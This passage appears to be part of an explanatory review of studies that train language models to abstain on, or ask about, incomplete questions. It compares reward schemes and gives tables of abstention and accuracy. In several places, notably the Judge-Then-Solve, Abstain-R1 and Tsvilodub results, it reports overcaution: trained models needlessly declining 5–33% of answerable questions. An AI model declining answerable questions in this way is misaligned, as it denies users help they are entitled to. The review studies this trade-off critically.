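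The researchers trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion on a mixture in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. Abstention rose by 14.7% on average, and reasoning became 44% shorter. For comparison, they also trained the same models with a reward for accuracy alone, and with a reward for accuracy minus a small penalty for every token beyond a set length.

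| Reward | Tokens of reasoning, unanswerable | Tokens of reasoning, answerable | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
| Accuracy and length | 243 | 275 | −9 points |
| New reward | 591 | 689 | −3 points |

The new reward halves the length of the reasoning on unanswerable questions without the large loss of accuracy that comes from penalising length in general. But it doesn't seem to be why the models abstain more. On incomplete school problems, it clearly beat the accuracy-only reward for one of the four models (79.2% versus 69.1%), tied for another, and did worse for the other two. On questions from *AbstentionBench*, accuracy-only training raised abstention more, though it also reduced correct answers more. Most of the improvement in abstention therefore probably comes from including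 unanswerable questions in the training set.

Some of the detailed results are also hard to reconcile with the small average loss. After 20 training steps, the Qwen3 model solved 95.4% of complete school problems and abstained on 76.6% of incomplete ones. After 200 steps, it solved 76.2% and abstained on 72.6%, so it got worse at both. Two of the other models lost about 20 points on complete problems between an early version and the final one. It is probably safer to stop training early and check the results when using this method.

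It is unclear whether the results hold for larger models, or for prompts that don't mention missing information, since the researchers used their warning throughout training and testing. The method also needs a second model to read every response during training.

### Training models to name the gap or ask about it

If a model only replies "I don't know", the user has to work out what is wrong with the question. Liang and colleagues therefore give a reward of 0.3 for abstaining on an unanswerable question and another 0.7 if the model's explanation matches a reference. A small model compares the explanation with the reference during training, and OpenAI's o4-mini does so in the final test.

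Training raised the share of unanswerable questions on which a 3B model abstained with the right reason from 0.6% to 55.1%, compared with 46.5% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The reward for explanations contributed only a little to this gain, since the model still reached 50.2% without it. Most of the improvement depended on an earlier stage, in which the model learned from 4,600 sample responses written by DeepSeek-V3. Without that stage, it abstained nearly as often but gave the right reason for only 8.5% of the questions. This may be because a small model rarely produces a correct explanation by chance, so reinforcement learning has few to reward.

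Tong and colleagues went further and gave the highest reward, 1, for asking about the missing fact. A formula earned 0.6 and a refusal 0.3, while an openly stated assumption lost 0.3 and a silent guess lost 1. About 30% of the training problems were incomplete. They compared this method with training that rewards only "I don't know", scoring both on the behaviour scale that gives 50 points for a refusal and 100 for a question.

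| Model | Trained on complete problems only | Trained to say "I don't know" | Trained to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.66 | 48.72 | 51.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.29 | 49.43 | 57.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.18 | 51.29 | 53.56 |

The method clearly reduces silent guessing, but the models did not learn to ask very often. A model that flatly refused every problem would score 50. Qwen3-8B scored three points higher than it did with "I don't know" training, the same gain as if it had switched from refusing to asking on 6% of the problems. Tong and colleagues found that refusals appeared early in training, while formulas and questions increased more slowly, so longer training might help.

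Qwen3-8B's score on complete school problems fell by 2.35 points, compared with 5.83 after "I don't know" training. Llama's score fell by 2.72 points, compared with 0.87 after "I don't know" training.

In the training used by Tong and colleagues, the exercise ends when the model asks its question, with no simulated user to answer it. The reward depends on the type of response and whether it identifies the gap. The model therefore never practises using an answer or discovering that its question was a poor one, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

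Noticing a gap and filling it are different skills. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, models mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one only 0.6% of the time when they had to say how many facts were missing, but they underestimated how many they needed and struggled to identify which ones. They often got more of the required information when they spread their questions over several turns than when they asked them all at once. Training with a simulated user who holds the missing facts and reveals them only in reply to a suitable question could give models practice at filling gaps. The simulated user should not see the solution, for the same reason as in tests of coding agents.

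### How often the methods cause needless abstention

Gu and colleagues provide the best comparison between prompting and training because they used the same models and tests for both. They compared the prompt that told models to check first with two kinds of training. One of these, plain reinforcement learning on a mixture of complete and incomplete problems, did no better than the prompt. It raised abstention to 52.7% for the smaller model and 63.6% for the larger, compared with 52.7% and 65.8% for the prompt.

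Their second kind of training, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model write a verdict on whether the question is answerable before solving it. If the verdict is no, the model must stop and abstain. The reward includes a point for consistency between the verdict and the final response. This training raised abstention to 88.5% and 72.4%, and the models acted on more than 99% of the gaps they recognised. But they also declined 7.6% and 5.3% of the complete questions, compared with 0.4% and 1.2% with the prompt alone.

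As with flags on clinical notes, whether that is a good trade-off depends on how common the gaps are. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 questions are incomplete.

| Method | Correct abstentions | Needless abstentions | Share of abstentions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to check first (14B model) | 53 | 4 | 94% |
| Judge-Then-Solve (14B model) | 89 | 68 | 56% |
| Abstain-R1 (3B model) | 68 | 184 | 27% |

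The first two rows are directly comparable. The third comes from a weaker model and a different test, so it is weak evidence of which training method is better. Judge-Then-Solve catches 36 more gaps than the prompt but also declines 64 more questions that it should have tried. That trade-off might be acceptable to a hospital but not to someone using a homework helper.

Teaching Abstain-R1 to abstain had considerable drawbacks. The final model declined 20.4% of answerable questions, slightly more than the untrained model's 18.8%. The same training without unanswerable questions lowered the rate to 0.5% and raised accuracy to 67.5%, ten points above the final model.

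Tsvilodub and colleagues' method has a similar problem. In a separate test, their trained Qwen3 model declined 18.4% of the questions it should have answered. Adding a probe that interrupts the model during its reasoning led to a worse rate, 33.3%.

### Whether the training carries over beyond mathematics

In the most striking case of transfer, Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on altered mathematics problems, and it then refused 94% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, compared with 1% after ordinary training. They conclude that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But all the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical, and a model that refused most factual questions would produce the same figure. Testing the conclusion would require a matching set of factual questions that have answers.

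Liang and colleagues did include answerable questions in one of their outside tests. Abstention on that test rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, while needless abstention rose only from 15.3% to 16.8%. This is better evidence of transfer, though the gain is far smaller than the 59-point gain on their main test, which drew on the same datasets as their training examples.

Judge-Then-Solve also seems to carry over somewhat to subjects other than mathematics. Its training problems were mainly mathematical, while its tests included history, advanced science and medical diagnosis. But the main results average these subjects with mathematics, so they don't show how well the method works in each.

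None of these studies tested its trained models on requests from real users. Tong and colleagues point out that a fact deleted from a logical problem may not resemble the vague and implicit gaps in what people write. Learning to find the missing sprint length gives a model little practice at noticing that a patient forgot to mention a medicine.
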